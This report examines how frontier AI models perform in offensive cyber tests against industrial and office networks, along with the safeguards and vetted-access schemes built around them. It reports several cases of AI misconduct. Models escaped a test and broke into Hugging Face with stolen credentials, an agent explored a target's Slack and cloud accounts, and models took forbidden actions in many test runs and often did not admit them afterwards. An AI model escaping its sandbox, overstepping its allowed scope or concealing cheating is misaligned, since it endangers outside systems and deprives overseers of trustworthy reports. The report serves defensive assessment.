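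This kind of investigation depends on the attackers being careless. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security firm CloudSEK uncovered the later campaign in a similar way, through a server the group had left exposed. If attackers secure their servers, outside investigators may have only the victims' records, which may not show that the attackers used an AI model.

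## Attack tests run with outside firms and laboratories

The Monterrey attackers never got past a login page, so the case doesn't show how much a model could help an intruder who did. Laboratory tests can go further because the testers own the equipment and can give a model access. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, ran such a test in 2025. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, the security company Frenos and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran others in 2026. All four tests measured what models can do. The US Government Accountability Office separately examined whether the protections on released products hold, in its covert test of four chatbots.

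| Tester | Target | Human help | Safeguards | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNNL | Simulated water treatment plant | Researchers chose the attack, built tools and gave guidance | Not reported | Rebuilt an attack of over 100 steps in three hours |
| Booz Allen | Factory testbed with real controllers | Network boundaries; approval before physical action | Not reported | Met all eight objectives, with one run taking just over 16 minutes |
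| Frenos | Industrial systems in a simulator | Target details, starting access and a list of possible actions | Not reported | Three of ten models produced working plans about 90% of the time |
| AISI | Hardened office network | The objective only | Off | Two of three models succeeded in every completed run |

### PNNL's water plant

PNNL tested Claude as a tool for adversary emulation, in which defenders imitate a known attack on their own network, fix any gaps in detection, and repeat the attack to see if the fixes work. This takes scarce skills, and IT Brew (2026) reports that professional penetration tests and full simulations can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

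The researchers, Loc Truong and Kristopher Willis, built a scaffold (or harness) called ALOHA, which is software that gives a model tools and returns the results to it. A user describes an attack in ordinary language, and Claude turns the description into actions on the network. The target was a realistic model of a water treatment plant. PNNL runs this model for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

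According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, PNNL estimates that rebuilding the attack took three hours instead of several weeks. PNNL (2026) says that ALOHA automates almost the whole process, with guidance from a person. Neither this account nor Dragos's account of Monterrey describes a timed comparison with people working without AI, which weakens both estimates. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that ALOHA took about an hour to turn a leaked playbook from the Conti ransomware gang into working techniques, which had taken someone 20 to 30 days a few years earlier. This comparison is slightly firmer, but it rests on a single recollection, and the two jobs may have differed.

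The time saving applies to rebuilding a known attack with tools that experts had prepared, which is easier than finding a new way into an unfamiliar plant. Claude did show some initiative by switching to another known method when a supplied tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer one of Anthropic's frontier models when the company published the results.

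Willis told IT Brew that a single IT worker could carry out adversary emulation with Claude and ALOHA. That would help a small utility, but an attacker with the same modest skills could benefit from a similar tool. Anthropic doesn't say in its post whether PNNL had Claude's ordinary safeguards switched on, so it is unclear from the test whether an ordinary customer would have got the same help.

### Booz Allen's factory

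Booz Allen gave the models it tested much less information to start with. Its isolated testbed in Chantilly, Virginia, imitates a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of IT and operational technology (OT) devices, real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the operators told the models the network's boundaries but supplied no code, engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models met all eight objectives. In the last test, one took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

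The 16-minute figure comes from one run, in which a model went from the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes the run as starting from a perimeter compromise, so the time may not include the first break-in. It is hard to say how typical this run was without the times for the other runs or the number of attempts behind each success. But even if a typical run took ten times as long, many utilities would struggle to respond before it finished.

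The models seem to have inferred a good deal about the plant. One identified a protective relay, which trips circuit breakers when it senses a fault, from its network traffic alone and marked it as safety-critical. Another found a gateway with live connections to fourteen OT devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. This is concerning because the attackers in Monterrey were guessing passwords for a gateway of broadly the same kind.

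Firewalls, network separation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start during one run. The models often worked around these obstacles. They mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. As in Monterrey, the main gain was speed, because one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

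Another test on real controllers went less smoothly. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) describes how Vedere Labs, the research arm of the security firm Forescout, used Claude to adapt an attack from one model of industrial controller to another. The researchers had to give Claude significant guidance, and they accidentally destroyed some of the hardware. Adapting an exploit is harder than using a default password, which may explain much of the difference between the two tests. The accident suggests that an attacker with AI help could do physical damage without intending to or understanding how.

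Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results because in September 2026 it launched a product for defending against autonomous AI attacks, alongside a report on the threat (Booz Allen, 2026). Published accounts of the factory test don't name the models, so outsiders can't repeat it or compare its results with the developers' own. They also leave out whether the models' safeguards were on. If the safeguards were on, the test revealed that they failed seriously, as well as revealing a strong capability.

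### What Frenos's percentages mean

Frenos tested whether ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment, but did not ask them to carry the attacks out (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). Each model received information about the target, the access it started with, the actions available and the objective, and had to put the actions in an order that would work. The researchers then checked in a simulator whether the plan would reach the objective.

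Most of the 16,980 tests were much smaller than a full plan. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* lists 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. The headline success rates are for the complete plans.

| Models | Share of plans that worked |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
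| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

These figures come from Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, an Italian article that lists the results for individual models. Three frontier models planned attacks successfully about nine times out of ten, while three others succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* instead gives the lower range as the "full success" rates of the three most advanced models, which could suggest that about 90% of the plans were viable but fewer than a third of those worked completely.

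Frenos uses two measures of success, which may have added to the confusion. Coverage is the share of attack routes on which a model succeeds at least once, and consistency is the share of all its attempts that succeed. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 20 routes and succeeds once on 18 of them. Its coverage is 90% and its consistency is 18%. Coverage would matter more to an attacker who could test plans in a simulator and discard the failures, while one with a single chance on a live network would need consistency.

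A real attack would take more than a plan that works in the simulator. The models did not have to find a target or break into it, and the researchers supplied the list of possible actions. Some plans skipped necessary steps or assumed access that the model didn't have. A competent person could correct such mistakes, but a beginner might not notice them. But Harry Thomas, Frenos's co-founder, told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple harness and that a better one could have improved the results.

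The best commercial models produced far more attack plans than the open-weight models. The simplest explanation is that they are better at planning. Yeni Şafak also claims that the difference reveals significant gaps in the models' safeguards, but open-weight models are easier to run without safeguards, so they should have produced more plans if safeguards explained the results.

Three commercial frontier models did worse than the best foreign open-weight model, perhaps partly because their safeguards made them refuse some of the tasks. Readers could check this only if Frenos published the number of refusals and said which safeguards were running. Neither Sabin nor Key4biz reports the claim about safeguards.

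Like Booz Allen, Frenos profits from concern about industrial attacks. CyberSecTools, a product directory, lists Frenos's main product as simulated penetration testing of OT networks. Frenos did not name the models it tested, so the public cannot tell whether the three strongest are available to everyone or only to vetted users.

### Zero Energy

AISI gave the models it tested a harder task than the other testers did, but on an office network with no industrial equipment. Its Zero Energy range, a simulated network for attack tests, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the models started with network access but no login credentials for the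 company's systems. They had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no planted route to the objective.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, after an unrelated technical problem cut a twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

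A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't prove that this model would always succeed. Even a 78% success rate would be remarkable on this network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This evidence differs in kind from Booz Allen's, where much of the success came from default passwords.

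Several of AISI's caveats weaken the result. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it. AISI had switched off one group of Windows security features for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest patches. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. A router error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do after an initial break-in than of how it would get in from outside.

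Other caveats suggest the result may understate the danger. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve performance. An earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computation the models used improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau.

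Zero Energy contains no pumps or controllers, but it is relevant to the Monterrey case, where good patching and careful handling of credentials seem to have kept the attackers from spreading through the utility's office network. Zero Energy suggests that such measures would be less reliable against an attacker who could use the newest models without safeguards. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

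SpecterOps, which built the range, has commercial ties to both model testing and the models' developer. It advertises simulated networks for testing models (*Cyber Ranges for AI*) and says it has belonged to OpenAI's programme for trusted cybersecurity users since April (SpecterOps, 2026). It would be better if the builder had no relationship with the developer. Still, AISI ran the test and published the test's weaknesses in detail, so I trust this result more than those of Frenos or Booz Allen.

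### Irregular and other testers for hire

Developers also use specialist firms to test their models. One is Irregular, whose researchers wrote the content-based framework for refusal decisions. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* tracks how models have scored over time on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Many of the scores come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, so the trend partly depends on the developers' own measurements. Some scores for older models were corrected downward because the models had seen related material in training.

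Outside testers often have little time. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its release, but now sometimes get as little as five days. The median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took almost two days, so a tester with five days could complete only two such runs in sequence. Running many at once would help, but would still leave little time to study the results or repeat a test that had a setup error.

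### Tests that reach real systems

A capability test can itself cause an attack if the model escapes the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped in this way and attacked Hugging Face. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the hacking challenge they had been set, and used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to get into its live systems. Because the models' cyber safeguards had been reduced, preventing an attack depended more on the isolation of the test environment.

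Xbow, whose AI agents look for security holes in clients' systems, told Axios about a similar problem in its own laboratory, where staff had forgotten to switch on an agent's guardrails. After breaking in, the agent used stolen credentials to explore the target's Slack workspace and examine its Amazon cloud accounts.

Models try to break the rules of a test often enough that testers should expect it. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of its cybersecurity test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. It defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Most attempts are presumably harmless, but the barriers around the test have to stop every harmful one. The models often did not admit the cheating afterwards, so testers need independent records of what a model did.

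AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that the institute separately monitored the models to keep them within the test. The router error therefore affected the result but did not expose anyone outside the test. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models from starting positions outside and inside the network. Booz Allen also isolated its testbed, and its human-approval rule protected the equipment from a model's mistakes.

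### Lessons for safeguards

Attacks as fast as those in these tests could finish before a developer begins investigating the account. Anthropic took up to two weeks to begin investigating GTG-1002, whereas the fastest Zero Energy run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and the Booz Allen run took 16 minutes. To stop such an attack, a developer has to interrupt it while the model is working. Long runs produce plenty of evidence (the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens), and an automated monitor could check the activity every few minutes.

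A classifier that looks mainly for malware would miss much of what Booz Allen's models did, because default passwords and ordinary equipment commands don't look like malware. The classifier would need to check what the model is connected to and how it gained access. A command to stop a motor is routine from a plant's own control software, but suspicious from an agent that has just spent ten minutes breaking in from the office network. Authorised testers would be flagged too, so they would probably need vetted access.

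Frenos's results concern an earlier stage, planning. Its models produced plans from information that the testers supplied. An attacker could carry out such a plan by hand, so restrictions on what an agent may do would not prevent this. The developer would also have to check the model's written answers, including those to users who never connect it to a network.

Requiring human approval before an AI agent takes physical action is a sensible default for a utility, as the hardware destroyed in the Forescout test shows. But it does little to stop an attacker, who would approve his own agent's actions.

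Developers also need to repeat their tests whenever the surrounding software changes. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which is separate from the factory test, argues that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that one model in that study declined a task because it had no credentials, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out, so a refusal by one version is weak evidence about another.

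The US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, an AI testbed that the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for power systems and other operational technology (OT). Users can change one component at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the target environment, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Most benchmarks, by contrast, give different models the same fixed tasks.

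With the first method, Frenos could have run the same plans with safeguards on and off and settled the argument about its commercial models. The second method would show how close a model is to becoming dangerous, which a pass-or-fail test cannot. Stormbreaker is intended for utilities, grid operators and technology suppliers as well as laboratories. Its value is still unproven because the announcement contains no test results.

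### The limits of capability tests

How much a released model would help attackers also depends on how often its safeguards fail. Suppose a model produces a working plan 90% of the time with its safeguards off, and one attacker in 20 (an invented figure) gets past the safeguards. About 4.5% of attackers would then get a working plan on their first try. If half of attackers got past the safeguards, 45% would. The capability test measures only the 90%, so the share of attackers who get past the safeguards has to be estimated from safeguard tests and evidence of real misuse.

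These tests also don't measure uplift, because none of them compared people with and without a model. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* made that comparison with participants at several levels of skill, half of whom had access to AI tools. The differences between the two groups in completing any of three full attacks were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The models may still have helped, because a study with too few participants can miss a real effect. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also much weaker than those that solved Zero Energy.

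Results from one kind of hacking may not carry over to another, so it is risky to describe a model as simply able or unable to hack. In Booz Allen's separate study, almost every model found a flaw that the testers had planted, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. The two Astra models did devise new techniques on Zero Energy. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different and the study came out before GPT-6.2 Astra.

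The tests also do not measure how much harm a model could do after reaching the machinery. Booz Allen's model moved a robotic arm, but wrecking a plant usually requires knowledge of the physical process, as was the case in the attack on the Israeli food producer's refrigeration. To test whether a model has that knowledge, testers would need process engineers to judge its plans, or equipment they can afford to break.

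## Claude Mythos Preview: early access for banks and infrastructure firms

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. It gave selected companies and software maintainers access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix their own security flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

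### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it, had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security and used in many firewalls. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user account into complete control of the machine. The maintainers have since patched the flaws in OpenBSD, the video software and Linux.

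Such flaws used to last because few people had the skill to find them. A model that finds them with little effort helps whoever uses it first. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared large-scale AI-driven attacks within the year. The company did not yet have classifiers that could reliably block the most dangerous answers. It planned to test new classifiers on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would do less damage.

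Announcing that a product is too powerful to release is also good advertising, so it helps if outsiders can check Anthropic's claims. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents, for many unpatched findings. Once the details are public, outsiders can use the hashes to check that Anthropic already had them in April.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic named eleven outside partners at the launch. Most were technology or security companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft. JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

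Participants were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. They were expected to test compiled programs without their source code, secure individual devices and run penetration tests, among other work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share lessons where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

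On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Power, water, healthcare and communications were now better represented. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

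By then, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. The 10,000 figure counts flaws found, so it doesn't show how much safer the software had become.

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the highest tier of its Cyber Verification Program.

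### Dragos's search of its own software

Dragos, which assessed the Monterrey intrusion, joined Glasswing to search its own products for flaws. Its software monitors the operational technology (OT) in power, water and gas networks, so a flaw in it could give an attacker a way past a utility's defences. Dragos said that most AI-assisted searches for flaws had been designed for office IT, and that OT software stays in service much longer.

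The model readily produced hundreds of findings, but most were wrong. It reported flaws in code that never ran, or that another part of the system already protected against. Dragos' *Refuted by Default* describes how the company filtered them:

1. Dragos first builds a map of the software: what outsiders can reach, which components trust each other, and which defences already exist.
2. AI agents search separate areas and report every plausible flaw. They may not discard any themselves. Dragos then merges the duplicates, because one early run spent 720 checks on about 40 distinct flaws.
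3. Other agents try to refute each finding. They see its location and suspected severity but not the argument for it, because a persuasive argument tended to win them over. If they are unsure, they reject the finding.
4. For most surviving findings, another agent must demonstrate the flaw in an isolated laboratory, three times from a clean start.
5. A final agent criticises the written case, and Dragos's engineers receive its criticism unedited.

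The third step probably matters most for anyone copying the method, but because it rejects every doubtful finding, it will discard some real flaws. Dragos tested each search method on six known findings and required it to rediscover at least four. The checking agents discovered through testing that one of the six was false. This suggests they can reject errors, but six findings are too few to estimate how many real flaws they miss.

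Dragos reports results from a sweep of one complete product release and from a separate series of tests on running systems.

| | Sweep of source code | Tests on running systems |
|---|---|---|
| Initial findings | 2,094 | 1,174 |
| Findings left after filtering | 440 | 313, of which 86 had a working demonstration |
| Combined attacks tried | 10 | 6 |
| Combined attacks confirmed in full | 5 | 3 |
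| Tokens used | About 400 million, plus 27 million for the combined attacks | About 78 million |

A combined attack links several flaws that are each tolerable alone. The sweep rated eight of its ten combined attacks critical, but only two kept that rating after the laboratory tests and final review. Other Glasswing partners may have checked their findings just as strictly, but if they didn't, many of the 10,000 flaws rated high or critical could be less serious than rated.

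These figures all come from Dragos, which sells the software it was testing and has an interest in appearing thorough. It says it fixed every flaw it identified. It also published an embarrassing failure, which makes its claims more believable. One run used 748 agents and 68.7 million tokens but confirmed no flaws, because the test account didn't have permission to reach the code under test. After Dragos corrected the account's permissions, a much cheaper run confirmed 12 flaws, four of them critical. A less experienced team could have taken the first result as proof that its software was safe.

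At Mythos Preview's list price, the 400 million tokens in the sweep would cost between $10,000 and $50,000, depending on the mix of input and output. A software supplier can afford that, but a small company would probably have more trouble finding staff who can build the laboratory and interpret the results.

### What an attack on a payment system would put at risk

JPMorganChase was the only financial institution among the named launch partners, which included no payment network or clearing house. Anthropic later said British financial institutions would get access too, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions*.

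Banks have reason to want it, because an attack on a bank mostly stays within ordinary IT, where Mythos Preview is strongest.

An attack on a clearing system, which works out what banks owe one another, may do more harm than theft. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B £100 million, and B needs that money to pay Bank C. If the clearing system stops, or its operators can no longer trust its records, C goes unpaid even though nobody attacked B or C. If someone had altered the records, restarting the computers wouldn't be enough, because the banks would first have to agree on the correct balances.

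The think tank OMFIF and the security company Giesecke+Devrient surveyed 25 central banks. Over 70% said that losing key payment systems completely for 24 hours would be a critical or significant threat to financial stability, according to a Reuters story reposted in *JUST IN* (seemorerocks, 2026). Only 8% expected offline payments to be widely available.

### How safeguards separate such an attack from fraud

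Anthropic's usage policy forbids both fraud and attacks on financial systems, but the later safeguards treat the two differently. The cyber classifiers for Fable 5 are meant to block security assessments of payment and interbank systems, so a bank's own testers need Specialized Access to run them.

Ordinary fraud is outside the cyber categories. A message impersonating a bank contains no exploit and need not involve a break-in, so a cyber classifier would have little to detect. Refusal training and account monitoring presumably do more to prevent fraud. Monitoring suits fraud fairly well because a fraudster usually contacts many victims, which leaves a pattern. It is less suited to an attack on a clearing system, where a single successful intrusion could be enough.

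Fraud and cyberattacks can overlap. Someone who breaks into a bank's systems to send false transfers is committing fraud, but the break-in should still trigger the cyber safeguards. An employee who misuses legitimate access to send false transfers may not trigger them, so the bank's own controls matter more in that case.

### What supervisors asked banks to do

In July 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to banks saying that AI could speed up the discovery and exploitation of flaws. It asked the most important banks to draw up action plans, improve monitoring and patching, and replace outdated systems, according to BNT's *ЕЦБ призовава банките да ускорят мерките за киберсигурност*, a Bulgarian report that draws on the Financial Times.

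At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors financial risks across borders, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He called cyber risk from frontier AI the most immediate concern for the financial system. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey wanted banks and their technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. That is the right scenario to plan for, because if many banks use the same software, a single flaw could expose all of them, and none could rely on the others to keep payments moving.

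Supervisors' usual tools don't fit this problem well. Martin Moloney, the FSB's deputy secretary general, said that making banks hold more capital was not necessarily the answer. Extra capital can absorb losses without getting a payment system running again. CNA's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warns* adds that governments treat such threats as national security matters and may disagree about what to do, which makes coordination harder.

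### The claims about broken encryption

Some reports in December 2026 went further. The Free Press Journal (2026), summarising a Financial Times article, wrote that US officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break the encryption protecting financial systems.

The statement that officials published on 2 December is weaker. The NSA (the National Security Agency), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued it. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies said AI firms had told them of new findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these findings did not present an immediate and widespread threat.

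The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the statement doesn't identify the affected systems. The statement mentions financial services as one of several critical sectors. Officials may have told journalists more in private, but what they have said publicly doesn't support the claim that anyone has broken the encryption banks use.

They don't rule out a serious problem either, since a threat that is neither immediate nor widespread can still matter a great deal to one bank. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that those who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy.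 He adds that the 3 December statement from the US standards agency, NIST (2026), names no algorithms.

Soghoian also warns against confusing these undisclosed discoveries with research that Anthropic has published. The published work has clear limits:

- In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had improved attacks on two encryption methods. One was HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The attack on its smallest version now takes about 2<sup>38</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>64</sup>, or roughly 67 million times fewer, but nobody uses HAWK yet. The other attack works on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES, a very widely used cipher, and is impractical even against that weakened version.
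- On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several newer encryption standards. One described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer with at least 2<sup>1000</sup> qubits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that it was no reason to panic about banking.

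Neither set of results breaks encryption that banks rely on today. The subject still seems to deserve attention, because the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and human experts had missed it for two years. Checking such work can take longer than producing it. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES result.

The lattice research slightly complicates the official advice. Governments want organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers, and its main standards use lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident in one family of lattices over the long term but still considers those standards among the strongest available. A group of outside cryptographers recommended continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break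 existing systems with far fewer resources. They also suggested combining methods based on different mathematics, so that one discovery wouldn't defeat them all.

### The bill for banks

Financial supervisors repeated the advice within days. The Bank of England told lenders on 2 December to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026). The Swiss regulator told institutions to plan the switch early, and the ECB was preparing another letter to large banks.

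Few banks seem ready for the transition. BNT cites a European Banking Authority survey of 85 banks in which only 8%, about seven, had a plan for it. BNT also reports a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a rushed transition could cost banks worldwide up to $25 billion, compared with about $12 billion for a gradual one.

Whether the extra $13 billion is worth spending depends partly on discoveries that most banks can't examine. Secrecy is sensible while a weakness remains unfixed, but it means these banks must trust what they are told about the urgency. The NSA gives another reason to move, saying that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. This matters more for a bank's identity records, which stay sensitive for decades, than for its old payment instructions.

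### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped reserving its strongest model for selected defenders. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reports that the company released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

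In April, a member of the public with a perfect jailbreak could not have tried it on Mythos Preview, because he had no access to the model. After June, he could open an account and try it on a model of the same class. The public's protection from that model's hacking ability then depended on the classifiers and account monitoring.

This lets an engineer at a utility use the strongest model for everything except the restricted work. The model also became cheaper. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, lists version 5.1 at 60% less than Mythos Preview.

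On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 the same month. The safeguards may have been almost finished by then, but the short interval makes outside tests of them especially important.

Both arrangements also depend on nobody stealing the model. According to The Free Press Journal, security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels in a RAND framework for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Security at the third level may stop criminals but not the most capable state hackers. A thief who ran the weights on his own computers would face no vetting, classifier or account monitoring.

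### How much the head start helps

The best argument for early access is that defenders can use the model better than attackers can. Dragos had the source code, design documents and test systems when it searched its products, while an outsider would have only compiled programs and public information. Even a few months' head start is valuable to a company that can fix its own software.

Early access helps a small utility much less directly. By June, Glasswing had about 200 members, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had access. Selecting organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people makes sense when places are scarce, but a town's water company will never meet that standard.

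Admitting suppliers is a reasonable answer to this objection, because one corrected product can protect every utility that installs the fix. But patching substations and power plants can take months or years, and often requires a planned outage, the supplier's help and regulatory approval, according to POWER, a trade magazine for the electricity industry. Attackers can study a published patch to learn what it fixes, so a utility that installs it late may for a while be in more danger than before the flaw became public.

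Some of the weaknesses that matter most to small utilities are outside the code. CyberAv3ngers relied on default passwords, and the Monterrey intruders tried to guess a password. Searching the supplier's source code wouldn't have fixed these problems, but an authorised penetration test with a strong model might have found them.

The head start may also be short. POWER quotes Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, as predicting that anyone with a credit card and computing power would have such an attack capability within months. His company sells security products, but in June Anthropic also expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since taken over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network, although OpenAI also reserves the model's full hacking ability for vetted users.

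A comparable open-weight model would be more dangerous, because anyone could remove its safeguards. In Frenos's planning test, the best open-weight model did far worse than the three strongest commercial models, which suggests that defenders still had some time, at least for this kind of task. Banks and software suppliers can use that time to patch. A small utility would probably gain more from changing its default passwords and disconnecting controllers from the internet, neither of which requires access to Mythos.

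## GPT-6 Astra: thresholds, blocking and vetted access

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking ability. As Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos, OpenAI offers one model under two sets of restrictions. The public version blocks most offensive security work, but vetted defenders can have many of those blocks lifted through a programme called Daybreak.

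### What High and Critical mean

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is capable enough to need stronger protection. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

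- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new way to attack a hardened target and carry out the attack from start to finish.

A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release, because it could do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

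Neither definition names critical infrastructure. "Critical systems" could cover a power grid, but OpenAI's own experts tested Astra on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI did consider infrastructure when it planned its safeguards, which it based on three catastrophes. One is the disruption of industrial control systems, operational technology (OT) or other critical infrastructure. The other two are a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars and an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software.

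Both levels concern hardened targets, and many utilities are not hardened. CyberAv3ngers got into water systems by using default passwords, and a model well below Critical could help with that. The rating is therefore a better guide to the danger to a large bank than to a small water company.

### From High to Critical in seven months

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. GPT-5.4, released in March, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical.

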